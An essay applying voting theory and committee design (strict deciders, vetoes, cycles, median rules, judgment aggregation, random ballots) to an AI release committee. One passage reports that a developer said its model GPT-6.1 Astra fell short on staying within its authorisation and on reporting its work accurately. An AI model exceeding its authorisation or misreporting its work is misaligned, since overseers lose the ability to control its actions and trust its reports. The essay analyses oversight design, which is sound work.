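Suppose a single decider has even prior odds and a cost ratio of 20, and for now can't investigate. The developer designs a test that every safe model passes, along with one unsafe model in twenty. After a pass, the odds that the model is safe are 20 to 1, just enough for her to approve it. A failure proves that the model is unsafe. If the developer let more unsafe models pass, she would reject every model. With even prior odds, the share of unsafe models that get through is one divided by the decider's cost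 ratio. The table shows the result for deciders of varying strictness, with society's cost ratio held at 20.

| Decider's own cost ratio | Unsafe models released | Expected loss for society |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 2.00 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.50 |
| 50 | 2% | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.10 |

If the decider weighs the two mistakes exactly as society does, the loss is 0.50, the same as from never releasing anything, because the developer gives her just enough evidence to win approval. A decider stricter than society gets better evidence without delaying any safe model.

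A member who can investigate is even more demanding. Suppose a member with a cost ratio of 20 can check models so easily that she would keep checking until she was 99 per cent sure. The developer prefers to supply that certainty himself, since her own checks might go against him. Only about 1 per cent of unsafe models then get through, and the expected loss falls to 0.10, although she never runs a test. The most demanding member in Akkar's sense is therefore the one who would insist on the most certainty if she were deciding alone, which depends on both her caution and how easily she can investigate.

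A cleverer rule could not improve on this by giving all seven members a reason to investigate. Evidence that just satisfies the strictest member would also satisfy each of the others, and none of them would think it worth investigating further. A member has most to gain from investigating when she alone decides, so sharing power with colleagues can't make her more willing to investigate. The developer can therefore publish the same test under any rule and win approval at least as often. But the strictest member already approves every good proposal, so any additional approvals under another rule must be of bad ones.

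### Why two earlier results disagree

Akkar's result settles, within his model, a disagreement between two earlier papers about whether a committee should require a large majority.

*Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies voters whose only evidence comes from a politician's public test. Unless the rule is unanimity, the politician can design the test so that different results win over different majorities. For example, suppose a committee of three decides by majority whether to release an AI model. The model has exactly one of three dangerous abilities, each equally likely, and each ability would harm the people that a different member represents. Each member would accept a 10 per cent risk to her own people, but not a one-in-three risk, so without a test they all vote against release. The developer then runs a perfectly accurate test that identifies the ability. The two members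 whose people are now known to be safe vote for release and outvote the third. The model is therefore always released, and each member's people still face the one-in-three risk that all three members had rejected.

A unanimity rule would stop this, because the third member would block the release. Alonso and Câmara give conditions under which most voters would choose a supermajority or unanimity rule to make the politician supply better information.

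In Persico's *Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (2004), members have to find all the evidence themselves, with no politician or lobbyist to supply it. According to Akkar, Persico concludes that requiring a large majority is often a bad idea because it discourages members from looking for evidence. On the seven-member committee with honest votes, a member's vote decides the outcome about 19 per cent of the time under simple majority but only 6 per cent under unanimity, so unanimity gives her less reason to spend a week running tests. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe say in *Get Rid of Unanimity* (2014), an earlier version of their paper on vetoes, that Persico finds unanimity best only if each member's information is precise enough.

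A demanding rule thus makes outsiders supply more evidence and members collect less. A company that tests its model thoroughly and publishes everything is closer to Alonso and Câmara's politician. A committee that has to do most of its own testing is closer to Persico's, and a very high threshold might leave it with little evidence to vote on. Akkar's committee has both sources, but the lobbyist can produce any evidence for free, so the members never need to collect their own.

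### Would the strictest member do as well with a real model?

Akkar's most doubtful assumption is that the developer is committed to publishing whatever the test shows. Suppose a company can quietly run ten variants of the test from the earlier example and publish only one that the model passes. Each variant passes every safe model and 5 per cent of unsafe ones. If the results are independent, an unsafe model has a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one variant. A decider who trusts the published pass has an expected loss of 4.01 instead of 0.50. If she suspects the selection, she will reject every model, including the safe ones. A charter could require the company to register its tests in advance, or have an outside evaluator run them and report directly to the committee.

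A developer also can't design any test it likes. No known evaluation passes every safe model and fails all but a chosen fraction of unsafe ones. Akkar gives a counterexample to the general guarantee in which the lobbyist has only two tests to choose from. If the stricter of two members decides, the committee approves 80 per cent of good proposals and 20 per cent of bad ones. If the more lenient member decides, it approves all the good ones and two-thirds of the bad ones. Neither arrangement is better on both counts, so the guarantee fails. But the case for a strict decider is still fairly strong, because on the example's payoffs even the lenient member would be better off letting her stricter colleague decide.

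The theorem also assumes that members don't investigate if they expect no one else to. Akkar chooses the equilibrium that the lobbyist likes best and acknowledges that there may be others. If members expect their colleagues to keep investigating, they may find it worthwhile to investigate too, and a committee could then learn more than a single decider.

Members must also agree on what a good outcome is. In the example of the three dangerous abilities, each member is strict about one danger and indifferent to the others, so no member is the strictest overall. If only the member worried about cyberattacks decided, the developer would have no reason to test for biological weapons. Giving each of the three a veto would protect them all, but it would also hold back the model whenever any one of the dangers is real.

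Finally, letting the strictest member decide requires knowing who that is. Candidates may exaggerate their caution to get the power, and a developer that helps choose the committee would prefer a decider who only seems strict. A member can also be too strict. In Akkar's model, the lobbyist can prove that a good proposal is good, so the result covers a member who approves only when she is certain. No one can prove that an AI model is good, so such a member would hold every release. It seems safer to give a strict, well-equipped member a veto alongside the committee's ordinary vote than to let her decide alone.

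### Captured, traded and delaying vetoes

An outsider who wants to stop a release has to win over four of the seven members under majority rule, but only one if each member has a veto. If a rival company has an independent 5 per cent chance of influencing each member, there is a 30 per cent chance that at least one will veto the release on its behalf.

The developer gains much less by capturing one of seven veto-holders than by capturing a single decider, because the other six can still object. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the developer has captured the single decider and that she then releases everything, those cases alone add 0.50 to the expected loss. This risk of capture is a strong practical objection to following Akkar's theorem literally.

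A member could also use her veto to bargain. She might withhold approval of a model she thinks is safe until the company funds her laboratory or changes an unrelated policy, and her bargaining power is greatest when everybody else wants the release. In the early years of the Security Council, the Soviet Union often used its veto to keep new members out of the United Nations. Bostrom and colleagues attribute some vetoes on the Council to national interests and others to honest disagreement about the common good.

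Requiring reasons for a veto helps only if somebody can check them. The United States defended its 2011 veto of a resolution on Israeli settlements by arguing that the resolution would hinder peace talks. An outsider can hardly tell whether such a reason is sincere. An AI committee can ask the vetoing member which test result worries her and what result would satisfy her. If she can't name either, her colleagues have grounds to suspect that she has another motive.

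A time limit on vetoes reduces delay. A veto could lapse after 30 days unless the member produces new evidence or a majority renews it. The clock should stop while the member waits for data from the developer, who could otherwise run it down by answering slowly. A longer limit, or none, would be sensible when the vote is about publishing a model's weights.

Another safeguard is to require a second member to support a veto. Bouton and colleagues suggest a similar rule, under which a proposal passes if a majority votes yes and no more than a set number object strongly. They compare it to the filibuster in parliaments and offer it as a conjecture. In the earlier example of the rival company, requiring two vetoes reduces the chance of a captured block from 30 per cent to about 4 per cent. A member who has found a serious flaw can probably convince one of six colleagues, which should be harder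 for a member protecting a rival's market share.

A veto that the committee can override has an effect only if the override takes more votes than an ordinary release. If five votes release a model and six can override a veto, using the veto raises the threshold from five to six. If release already takes six votes, those same six can override the veto. The committee would then have to choose a lower threshold for ordinary releases or leave the veto without an internal override, perhaps with an appeal to an outside body.

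Removing the veto can also shift the abuse from the vote to the discussion. In their 2014 version, Bouton and colleagues note that a member with a veto can be open about opposing a proposal for private reasons. Under majority rule, she needs other members' votes, so she has a reason to claim that her evidence is bad when it isn't.

Overrides and second signatures are least suitable when a release would harm the people one member represents and benefit everyone else. She may find no one to co-sign her veto, and the veto was meant to protect them even against a large majority. A charter could exempt such vetoes from the override if the member can document the harm, and let the developer lift them by removing the harm or compensating the people affected.

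## Majority votes with several options or several questions

The thresholds and vetoes compared so far apply to a choice between release and hold. A committee may have a third option, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-6 Astra but limited access to its strongest hacking tools. It may also have to settle several claims about a model before release. In both situations, majority votes can contradict one another even when each member's views are consistent.

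### Majority rule with two options

Suppose each member prefers either release or hold, and would keep that preference whatever her colleagues' tests showed. Majority rule is then strategyproof, because a vote for release can never make release less likely.

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only rule for two options with all of these properties:

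- It gives a definite result for every set of votes, though that result may be a tie.
- It treats all members alike, so it makes no difference who casts which vote.
- It treats both options alike, so if every member switched sides, the result would switch too.
- If the vote is tied or an option is ahead, and one member moves towards that option, the option wins.

Every other rule violates at least one of these conditions. Giving one named member a veto treats members differently. Requiring six votes to release a model, and holding it otherwise, treats the options differently because any two members can hold it.

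A committee with a cost ratio of 20 has good reason to treat the options differently, so May's theorem is a weak argument for a simple majority there. A higher threshold is also strategyproof, because a vote for release can't make release less likely even when six votes are required.

### Majorities that run in a circle

Now let the seven members choose between full release (R), limited release (L) and hold (H), with these preferences:

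| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | R | L | H |
| Two | L | H | R |
| Two | H | R | L |

The two members in the bottom row would rather hold the model, but they think a limited release is the worst outcome, perhaps because it gives a few large customers powerful hacking tools before anyone else can prepare defences.

Five of the seven members prefer R to L, five prefer L to H, and four prefer H to R. Whatever the committee chooses, a majority prefers another option. If all six possible rankings were equally likely and members ranked independently, a committee of seven would produce such a cycle about 7.5 per cent of the time. Real members' rankings are rarely that random, so the actual rate could be much higher or lower.

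The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* notes that it is easy to find cases where different methods pick different winners from the same ballots, and this is one. If the committee counts only first choices, full release wins with three votes against two and two. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, full release wins again, with eight points against seven and six. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes, but L and H tie for last. If the committee removes L, the model is held by four votes to three. If it removes H, full release wins by five votes to two. The release decision would therefore depend on a tie-breaking rule that nobody thought about.

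### Whoever sets the order of votes

Committees often decide among three options by holding two majority votes. Members first choose between two of the options, and the winner then faces the third. *Complexities of Majority Voting* calls a fixed order of this kind an agenda and says that Anglo-American legislatures generally use "amendment agendas". The table shows the result for each possible order.

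| First vote | Winner then meets | Result if everyone votes honestly | Result if everyone looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| R against L | H | H | L |
| L against H | R | R | H |
| H against R | L | L | R |

With honest votes, the option that enters last always wins. In the top row, R beats L by five votes to two and then loses to H by four to three, so the three members who favour full release get their last choice, H. If they vote for L in the first round instead, L beats R by five to two and then beats H by the same score. L would still win if only two of the three switched.

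In the middle row, the two members who favour limited release can avoid their last choice in the same way, by voting for H in the first round. In the bottom row, the two who favour hold can vote for R. So the person who sets the order can still get any of the three results, as long as she knows whether the members will vote honestly or look ahead.

Anyone who decides which options reach the committee has the same power. If the developer may put only one proposal to a vote against a hold, it will propose limited release, which passes five to two, rather than full release, which fails four to three.

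The safest charter probably puts hold in the final vote every time. The committee then can't release anything, fully or partly, unless the required number of members prefer that release to a hold. In the bottom two rows, the final vote can be between R and L, with hold already eliminated.

A high threshold can prevent a circle, but it doesn't solve the whole problem. With seven members and three options, requiring five votes for every majority makes a circle impossible. A circle would need three majorities of five, or 15 votes in total, which is more than two per member. At least one member would therefore have to prefer R to L, L to H and H to R, which no consistent ranking allows. With four options, the committee would need a threshold of six votes to rule out a circle.

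But a committee can still complete most of a cycle. Suppose the model is on hold and every motion needs five votes. In March, a motion for limited release passes by five votes to two. In June, a motion to open access to everyone passes by the same margin. Four of the seven members prefer a hold to full release, but they are one vote short of restoring it.

The two members who favour limited release can prevent this if they see it coming, but only by voting against limited release in March. If the charter required six votes for the wider release, they could vote for limited release, and the March motion would pass while the June motion would fail. A higher threshold for the later stage of a release therefore protects the later decision and also makes it safer for cautious members to approve the first stage.

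### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that changing how ballots are counted generally cannot remove the reason to misreport. Their theorem covers every rule that picks a single winner from members' rankings without using chance and lets members rank the options in any order. If at least three options can win under such a rule, either one member is a dictator, whose favourite among those options always wins, or some member can sometimes gain by misreporting her ranking.

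The seven rankings above are enough to prove this for any rule that chooses an option whenever it beats each of the others head to head. No option in these rankings beats all the others, but the rule must still choose one.

- If it chooses H, the three members who favour full release can rank L first. L then beats both other options by five votes to two.
- If it chooses R, the two who favour limited release can rank H first. H then beats both other options by four votes to three.
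- If it chooses L, the two who favour hold can rank R first. R then beats both other options by five votes to two.

In each case, a group of voters avoids the outcome they all rank last by changing their ballots. A single member can also gain alone. If the members change their ballots one at a time, the first change that alters the result must replace their last choice with something they prefer, so the member who makes that change gains.

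A rule can avoid the theorem's result by using chance, as a random ballot does, or by limiting the choice to two options, although someone must then choose those two.

### How often misreporting pays

The theorem shows only that every such rule has some set of preferences for which misreporting would benefit a member. It doesn't establish how common those cases are, or how much a member has to know about her colleagues to recognise one. A rule fails the test whether she could exploit it every week or only once in a thousand votes.

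Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, tried to measure the difference. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks to misreport preferences under eight voting methods, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 options. Each network played one voter, and all the others voted honestly. The network received its voter's valuation of the options and partial information about the rest of the group, such as which option would win each head-to-head vote, and then chose a ranking to submit. The researchers scored each network by its voter's gain over voting honestly, as a share of the gap in value between her best and worst options.

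Point scoring did badly. In the usual version, the Borda count, last place earns nothing and each higher place earns one more point. A network that had only the winner of each head-to-head vote as information could gain a lot by exploiting it. Its inventor, Jean-Charles de Borda, seems to have expected this, since he said he intended his method "for only honest men".

Instant runoff was much harder to exploit with partial information, although a voter who knew everyone's ranking could exploit it quite well. This resistance may be weaker in a committee of seven than in a large electorate, because members who have worked together for years may know one another's rankings fairly well. Minimax and Split Cycle, which both compare options head to head, were the most resistant methods overall. When voters and options were placed at random on a two-dimensional map and each voter preferred nearby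 options, even the best networks could not learn to exploit either method.

Minimax chooses the option whose worst defeat is the narrowest. In the example, R loses to H by one vote, while L and H each have a defeat by three, so Minimax chooses full release. Split Cycle, which ignores the narrowest majority in each circle, also chooses full release, even though four of the seven members would rather hold the model. Both methods treat all options alike, so they can't account for one mistake being more serious than another.

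The experiment also had only one strategic voter at a time. Holliday and colleagues leave open what happens when everyone tries to misreport, and the outcome can be worse than any single voter's gain suggests.

### How everyone's last choice can win

Suppose the committee has a fourth option, W, to publish the model's weights. All seven members think this is reckless and rank it last. Their other preferences stay the same. The committee uses the Borda count, which gives three points for first place, two for second, one for third and none for last. If everyone votes honestly, R gets 15 points, L 14, H 13 and W none.

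The two members who favour limited release can do better by ranking W second, which moves R and H down on their ballots. L then wins by 14 points to 13. If only the two who favour hold rank W second, H rises from third place to a tie with R. The three who favour full release have no reason to misreport if everyone else is honest, but if they expect the supporters of L to misreport, they can make R win by ranking W second too.

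If all three groups do this at once, W gets second place on all seven ballots:

| Option | Points with honest ballots | Points if every group ranks W second |
|---|---|---|
| Full release (R) | 15 | 11 |
| Limited release (L) | 14 | 9 |
| Hold (H) | 13 | 8 |
| Publish the weights (W) | 0 | 14 |

The committee has chosen to publish the weights, an irreversible step that nobody wanted. How each group orders the options below W makes no difference. Even if every other member ranked R third, R would get only 13 points.

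Counting head-to-head majorities would still elect W on the ballots as cast, because W beats R by four votes to three and each of the other two options by five to two. Instant runoff would eliminate W immediately, since no one ranks it first. But it seems better to keep such an option off the ballot. The committee could first hold a yes-or-no vote on whether each proposed option is acceptable, then rank only those that pass.

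The outcome depends on a miscalculation, since any group that foresaw it would have backed down. Such a miscalculation is easy to imagine on a committee with a secret ballot and no discussion.

### Taking the median

When the options lie on a single scale, a committee can choose the median of its members' preferred options, which gives them no reason to misreport. Suppose seven members are deciding how many days to delay a launch, and they want 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 days. If the committee takes the average, the delay is 30 days, but the member who wants 60 can raise it to exactly 60 by asking for 270. If the committee takes the median, the fourth of the seven numbers in order, the delay is also 30 days, and that member can't raise it by asking for more.

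The median also works for degrees of access. Each member names her preferred level on a scale from hold through limited release to full release, and the committee adopts the fourth-strictest answer. A member who wants something stricter than the result can't change it by naming an even stricter level. She can change it only by naming a level more permissive than the result, which moves it further from what she wants.

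This argument requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that each member has a favourite level and, of any two levels on the same side of it, prefers the nearer one. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median member's favourite then beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote, so majority preferences can't form a cycle. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median belongs to a larger family of strategyproof rules. A committee can add imaginary members with fixed votes before it takes the median, and each real member still does best by answering honestly.

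The committee can make the rule as cautious as it likes by choosing how the imaginary members vote. Suppose it adds five who always vote for the strictest level and one who always votes for the most permissive. The middle of the 13 votes is then the second-strictest answer among the seven real members. This is a six-of-seven threshold at every step, because a level of access is allowed only if at least six real members want that level or a more permissive one. Taking the strictest real answer would require unanimity.

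The threshold can also rise along the scale. A committee might require five votes for access through an API and six for publishing the weights, since a mistake with the weights is harder to undo. Suppose one member wants to hold the model, one wants API access and five want to publish the weights. Six members want at least API access, which is enough, but only five want to publish the weights, so the committee chooses API access. The rule is still strategyproof as long as a more permissive level never needs fewer votes than a less permissive one.

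In the earlier example, the two members who favour hold don't have single-peaked preferences, because they rank L last even though it lies between H and R. Reordering the options doesn't help. When preferences are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle option last, but here each of the three options is some member's last choice.

With honest answers, the median is L. One of those two members can then change the median to R, which she prefers to L, by saying she favours full release, even though she most wants to hold the model. If the committee took the second-strictest answer instead of the median, the result would be H, and nobody could gain by misreporting. A stricter rule can therefore sometimes remove the incentive to misreport, but it is not guaranteed to.

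A chair can check the condition by asking whether anyone regards a middle option as the worst. If someone does, the scale is probably missing a consideration, such as who gets access first. When options differ in several respects, such as who may use the model and which of its tools are switched off, they usually don't fit on a single scale. Whichever package the committee chooses, a majority would then nearly always prefer some other package. The committee can take a separate median for each feature, but this works only if members' views on one feature don't depend on what the committee decides about the others.

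As with votes between two options, the guarantee covers members' preferences but not their evidence.

### Voting on the reasons for a release

Suppose a model may be released only if it stays within its authorisation (claim A) and reports its work accurately (claim B). OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on both points. Three committee members accept both claims, two accept only A, and two accept only B.

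| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Claim A | 5 | 2 |
| Claim B | 5 | 2 |
| Both claims, so release | 3 | 4 |

The committee releases the model if it votes on each claim and draws the conclusion from the results, but holds it back if it votes only on the conclusion, even though each member's views are logically consistent and the same in both cases.

Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. In the standard example, a defendant is liable only if there was a contract and he breached it. A majority of the judges may accept each point even though a majority would find him not liable. Grossi and Pigozzi (2012), in *Judgment Aggregation*, quote Kornhauser and Sager, who admitted they had "no clear understanding of how a court should proceed" in such cases.

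Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in 2002 that other voting rules share this problem with majority voting. On linked questions like these, any rule will sometimes produce contradictory findings if it treats all members alike, always gives an answer, and decides every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. A committee therefore has to decide whether the votes on the claims or the vote on the conclusion takes priority.

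### Which method makes fewer mistakes

*The doctrinal paradox* (Alabert and Farré, 2018) compares the methods by how often each one wrongly approves and how often it wrongly rejects. It also proposes an intermediate rule, which approves if the members who accept both claims outnumber those who reject A and also outnumber those who reject B. In the example, three members accept both claims, two reject A and two reject B, so this rule releases the model. On a committee of seven, this is the only split for which this rule and a vote on the conclusion give different results.

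To compare the rules numerically, suppose each member judges each claim correctly with probability 0.7 and errs independently on the two claims. Assume also that an unsafe model fails exactly one claim, which makes it harder to catch than a model that fails both. As before, half of the models are safe, the cost ratio is 20 and everyone votes honestly.

| Rule | Chance of holding a safe model | Chance of releasing an unsafe one | Expected loss |
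|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, four votes on each | 23.6% | 11.0% | 1.22 |
| In-between rule | 47.4% | 4.3% | 0.67 |
| Conclusion only, four votes | 52.2% | 3.9% | 0.65 |
| Claim by claim, five votes on each | 58.1% | 1.9% | 0.48 |
| Claim by claim, six votes on each | 89.1% | 0.1% | 0.46 |
| Conclusion only, five votes | 79.0% | 0.6% | 0.45 |
| Never release | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |

With simple majorities, voting claim by claim approves far more safe models than voting on the conclusion, but it also releases nearly three times as many unsafe ones. The two methods disagree on 29 per cent of safe models and 7 per cent of unsafe ones. Of the three simple-majority rules, voting claim by claim has the lowest expected loss if a wrongful release is less than about 3.5 times as bad as a wrongful hold. The in-between rule is best from there up to a ratio of about 12.7, and voting on the conclusion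 is best above that.

Alabert and Farré prove that voting claim by claim is always the best of the three rules when the two mistakes are equally bad. When a wrongful approval is worse, the best rule depends on how much worse it is and how accurate the members are. In their example of a committee of 11, where a wrongful approval is 20 times as bad as a wrongful rejection, the best rule is a vote on the conclusion if members are right about each claim 60 per cent of the time, the in-between rule at 75 per cent, and voting claim by claim at 90 per cent.

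A vote on the conclusion is particularly prone to error when the model is safe. A member who is right about each of two claims 70 per cent of the time will accept both claims, when both are true, only 49 per cent of the time. The more such members a committee has, the less likely a majority is to approve a safe model. To avoid this problem, members' accuracy on each claim must be above about 71 per cent (the square root of one half), or above about 79 per cent if there are three claims.

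Alabert and Farré call the paradox solved, since a committee that knows how accurate its members are and how serious each kind of error is can work out which rule to use. However, they compare only rules based on simple majorities and mention higher thresholds as an extension. In the seven-member example, the threshold matters more than the method. With a good threshold for each method, the expected losses are 0.46 and 0.45, and neither is much better than never releasing anything.

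The calculation also assumes that members assess the two claims independently. If a model misreports its own work, the tests of whether it stayed within its authorisation may be misleading too. A member who is wrong about B would then often be wrong about A, so a committee that treated two five-to-two votes as separate findings would be too confident.

### Which method members can manipulate

Voting claim by claim gives some members a reason to misreport their views. In the example, the committee is about to release a model that four of the seven members want to hold. If the two who accept only claim A vote against A as well as B, A fails by four votes to three and the committee holds the model. The two who accept only B could do the same with B.

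Dietrich and List analyse this kind of manipulation in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007). They show that voting claim by claim is strategyproof if members care only that the committee's finding on each claim matches their own, but not if they care only about the final decision. Supporters of voting on reasons often expect discussion to make members care about the reasons, but Dietrich and List treat this as an empirical question. On an AI committee, a member who thinks she is preventing a dangerous release will probably care more about the release than about the committee's finding on each claim.

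Members who care only about the decision can safely reject both claims if they want to hold the model and accept both if they want to release it. Each claim then gets three votes for and four against, and the committee holds the model, just as it would if it voted on the conclusion. Dietrich and List prove that the two methods always lead to the same decision when members vote this way.

At a cost ratio of 20, this lowers the committee's expected loss with simple majorities from 1.22 to 0.65. But the record now contains false findings that the model neither stays within its authorisation nor reports its work accurately, although on each question five of the seven members believe that it does. The developer might spend months fixing the wrong thing, and a later committee might treat the findings as precedent.

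A vote on the conclusion alone is strategyproof, since it is a choice between two options, but the votes may still not reflect the evidence. Dietrich and List give the example of an oil company's owner who believes that carbon dioxide causes warming but wants the group to deny it because he would otherwise pay more tax. A developer's representative may doubt a model and still want the committee to approve it, and no method of counting the votes can correct for that.

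The drawback of voting on the conclusion is that the committee reaches no finding on either claim. Dietrich and List prove a counterpart of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for linked questions like these. If a rule always gives complete and consistent findings, and every finding can be yes or no depending on the votes, the rule is either manipulable or a dictatorship.

They suggest that a committee could accept incomplete findings. If it requires five of seven votes for any finding, and all members agree that release requires both claims to be true, its findings can't contradict one another, for the same reason that five votes rule out a circle among three options. But in the example, both claims would get five votes, while neither release nor hold would. The outcome would then depend on the default. If the default were to hold, the committee would hold the model back after accepting both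 reasons for releasing it.

Another remedy is for members to agree on how the questions relate. Majority findings are consistent if the members can stand in a line so that, for each question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The example fails this test. If the three members who accept both claims stand in the middle, the line separates yes from no on A and on B, but the members who want to release the model have opponents on both sides. Discussion might make a suitable line possible, for instance if the two groups of doubters found that they were worried about the same kind of failure.

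It may be best to let the vote on the conclusion decide and only record the members' views on each claim. The members then have less reason to misreport those views. The developer learns that two members doubt that the model reports its work accurately and two others doubt that it stays within its authorisation. Convincing either pair would turn a four-to-three vote against release into a five-to-two vote in favour.

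## Deciding by a randomly drawn ballot

A committee choosing among three or more options can remove members' reason to misreport their preferences by leaving the choice partly to chance. Under a random ballot, also called lottery voting or random dictatorship, each member writes down her favourite option, and the chair draws one ballot at random and carries out the option written on it. In the earlier example of circular majorities, three members favour full release, two favour limited release and two favour a hold, so full release has a 43 per cent chance and the other two options have 29 per cent each.

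For each of the three members who want full release, there is a one-in-seven chance that the chair draws her paper. If so, her paper decides the outcome, so naming anything but her favourite would give her something she likes less. If the chair draws another paper, hers has no effect. She therefore can't gain by misreporting, however strongly she feels and whatever she knows about the other ballots. She had good reason to switch to limited release when the committee voted on the options in pairs, but switching here would only move a one-in-seven chance from her first choice to her second.

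### Gibbard's theorem on voting with chance

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, worked out which other rules are strategyproof in this sense. He considered rules under which each voter ranks a finite list of options without ties, and the rankings determine each option's probability of winning. A voter manipulates such a rule if she submits a false ranking that gives her a better expected result than her true one. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever do this, whatever the voters' rankings and however strongly she prefers each option to the one below it.

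The theorem states that every strategyproof rule of this kind is equivalent to a draw, with fixed probabilities, among simpler rules. Each simpler rule either depends on one voter's ballot alone or allows only two fixed options to win. The random ballot is a draw among seven rules that each depend on one member's ballot. A committee could also draw two options at random and choose between them by majority vote, which would give each option in the circle a one-third chance of winning. Choosing between these two procedures by coin toss is also strategyproof.

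Few rules are strategyproof because a strategyproof rule must meet two demanding conditions. Moving an option up a ballot must never reduce its chance of winning. And if a voter changes only the order of her top few options, their combined chance of winning must stay the same. Otherwise, a voter who liked her top two about equally and hated the rest would swap the two whenever that raised their combined chance. Counting first choices fails the second condition, since a voter whose favourite can't win may be able to make her second choice win by putting it first.

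The random ballot is the only rule left if the committee also requires two more things:

- With at least three options, an option never wins if everyone prefers some other option to it. Drawing two options from a hat fails this test. All seven members might prefer a monitored limited release to an unmonitored one, but if the hat produced the unmonitored release and publication of the weights, the monitored release could not win. Gibbard credits the economist Hugo Sonnenschein with the result that a strategyproof rule meeting this condition must draw one voter and give her her first choice.
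- The rule treats all members alike, so each has the same chance of being the one drawn.

*The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance* (Barbera 1977) proves that such mechanisms are either manipulable or dictatorial if they also satisfy a unanimity condition.

Gibbard called mixtures of this kind "grossly defective" as a way of making community decisions, and one of his proofs shows a serious defect, which is that every member may prefer another option to the draw. Suppose three members want full release and four want a hold. Each values her favourite at 1, limited release at 0.8 and her last choice at 0. The draw has an expected value of 0.43 for the first group and 0.57 for the second, so all seven would rather have limited release for certain. But limited release can't win, because nobody names it as her favourite. Gibbard proved that with three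 or more options, a dictatorship is the only strategyproof rule that never produces a lottery everyone would trade for something better.

The seven could agree beforehand to write "limited release" on every ballot. Each would then do better by secretly writing her real favourite, for the same reason that the rule is strategyproof.

### The case for the random ballot

In *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, Saunders (2010) gives a qualified defence of the random ballot. He mainly aims to show that majority rule needs a better justification than it usually gets, because the random ballot is just as democratic and treats voters just as equally.

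1. A group's decisions should respond to what its members say they want. A coin toss between the options fails this test because it ignores the votes.
2. Each member should have equal influence, or at least an equal chance of influence.
3. Majority rule does not always provide this. If five people in a group of nine always vote together, the other four have no influence at all.
4. A random ballot gives every member the same chance of deciding, and gives each option a chance proportional to its votes.
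5. So where a minority would otherwise lose every time, a random ballot may be fairer than majority rule.

Saunders adapts an example from the political theorist Peter Jones to show why proportional chances might be fair. Three-quarters of a society care only about cost, and one-quarter would pay more for beauty and a clean environment. If the two groups disagree on four decisions, majority rule gives the larger group all four. Tossing a coin for each decision would give each group two on average, which seems too generous to the smaller one. Drawing a random ballot each time would give the smaller group one on average.

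He also answers the claim that majority rule lets the most people live by their own choices. If five people outvote the same three on eight decisions, people get their way 40 times in total. If the five got their way on five decisions and the three on the other three, the total would be only 34, but all eight people would have had some say. May's theorem covers only rules that don't use chance, so it doesn't settle the matter in favour of majority rule either.

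The second premise is the easiest to doubt, because an equal chance of influence is different from equal influence. Once a ballot is drawn, one of the seven members has decided the outcome alone. The difference may hardly matter over many decisions, but it matters a lot if the committee makes one decision that it can't take back.

The name "lottery voting" comes from the law scholar Akhil Amar, whose *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting* (1984) proposed electing a legislature by drawing one ballot in each district. Every voter in a district would have the same chance of deciding who represents it. A party with 5 per cent support everywhere would win between two and eight of a hundred seats about nine times in ten. Within a district, different parties would win over the years, and a majority that might lose the next draw would have a reason to treat the minority well.

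Amar also argued that a lottery would give candidates more reason to seek votes beyond a bare majority. Under majority rule, 51 per cent of the vote wins the seat as surely as 90 per cent, but in a lottery it gives a much lower chance of winning. The same reasoning applies to a developer that tries to buy votes on a committee. Suppose a release is worth 7 million dollars to the developer, and three of the seven members already support it. A fourth vote is worth the full 7 million under simple majority, but only 1 million under a random ballot, where it raises the chance of release from three-sevenths to four-sevenths.

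But a random ballot makes the first vote more valuable to a developer seeking approval. If nobody supports the release and the developer can afford to bribe only one member, the bribe is useless under majority rule but gives the release a 14 per cent chance under a random ballot. A random ballot is therefore a poor defence against a single captured member, even though it makes a bare majority less valuable.

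### Objections and replies

Most people's first objection is probably that extremists might win. Saunders replies that courts can strike down unjust policies, as they do when a majority adopts them, and that the rule could ignore any option with less than, say, 10 per cent of the votes. Saunders also argues that the voting rule affects how people vote, since people may vote for extremists under majority rule because they are confident that the extremists will lose. *Combining Lotteries and Voting* (Saunders 2011) repeats this last point.

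These replies work less well for an AI committee. On a committee of seven, a 10 per cent minimum excludes no option that receives a vote, because one vote is 14 per cent. A higher minimum would give a member with an unpopular favourite a reason to vote for something else. A law could keep an obviously reckless option off the ballot, but the committee is voting because nobody yet knows whether releasing the model would be reckless.

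Another objection is that people have less reason to compromise if they have some chance of getting everything they want. Saunders suggests public voting, so that members have to defend unreasonable demands and can check that others keep their side of a bargain. This might help the seven members agree on a limited release, but it would have to work through reputation, since a member can still gain under the rule by breaking the bargain.

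A minority may also lose every draw. A group with a quarter of the votes has a 32 per cent chance of losing all four decisions in the earlier example. Saunders accepts this because he thinks fairness depends on the procedure, and even an unlucky minority has a real chance in the next vote. Fixed turns would guarantee the minority some wins, but each group would then try to schedule the most important decisions for its own turn.

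Under a random ballot, each person a side wins over improves its chances, but a side that moves opinion from an even split to 75 against 25 can still lose. This might seem to make discussion pointless. Saunders replies that good arguments can also fail to change the result under majority rule. A minority that grows from 10 to 40 per cent during a debate has plainly been persuasive, but it still loses the vote.

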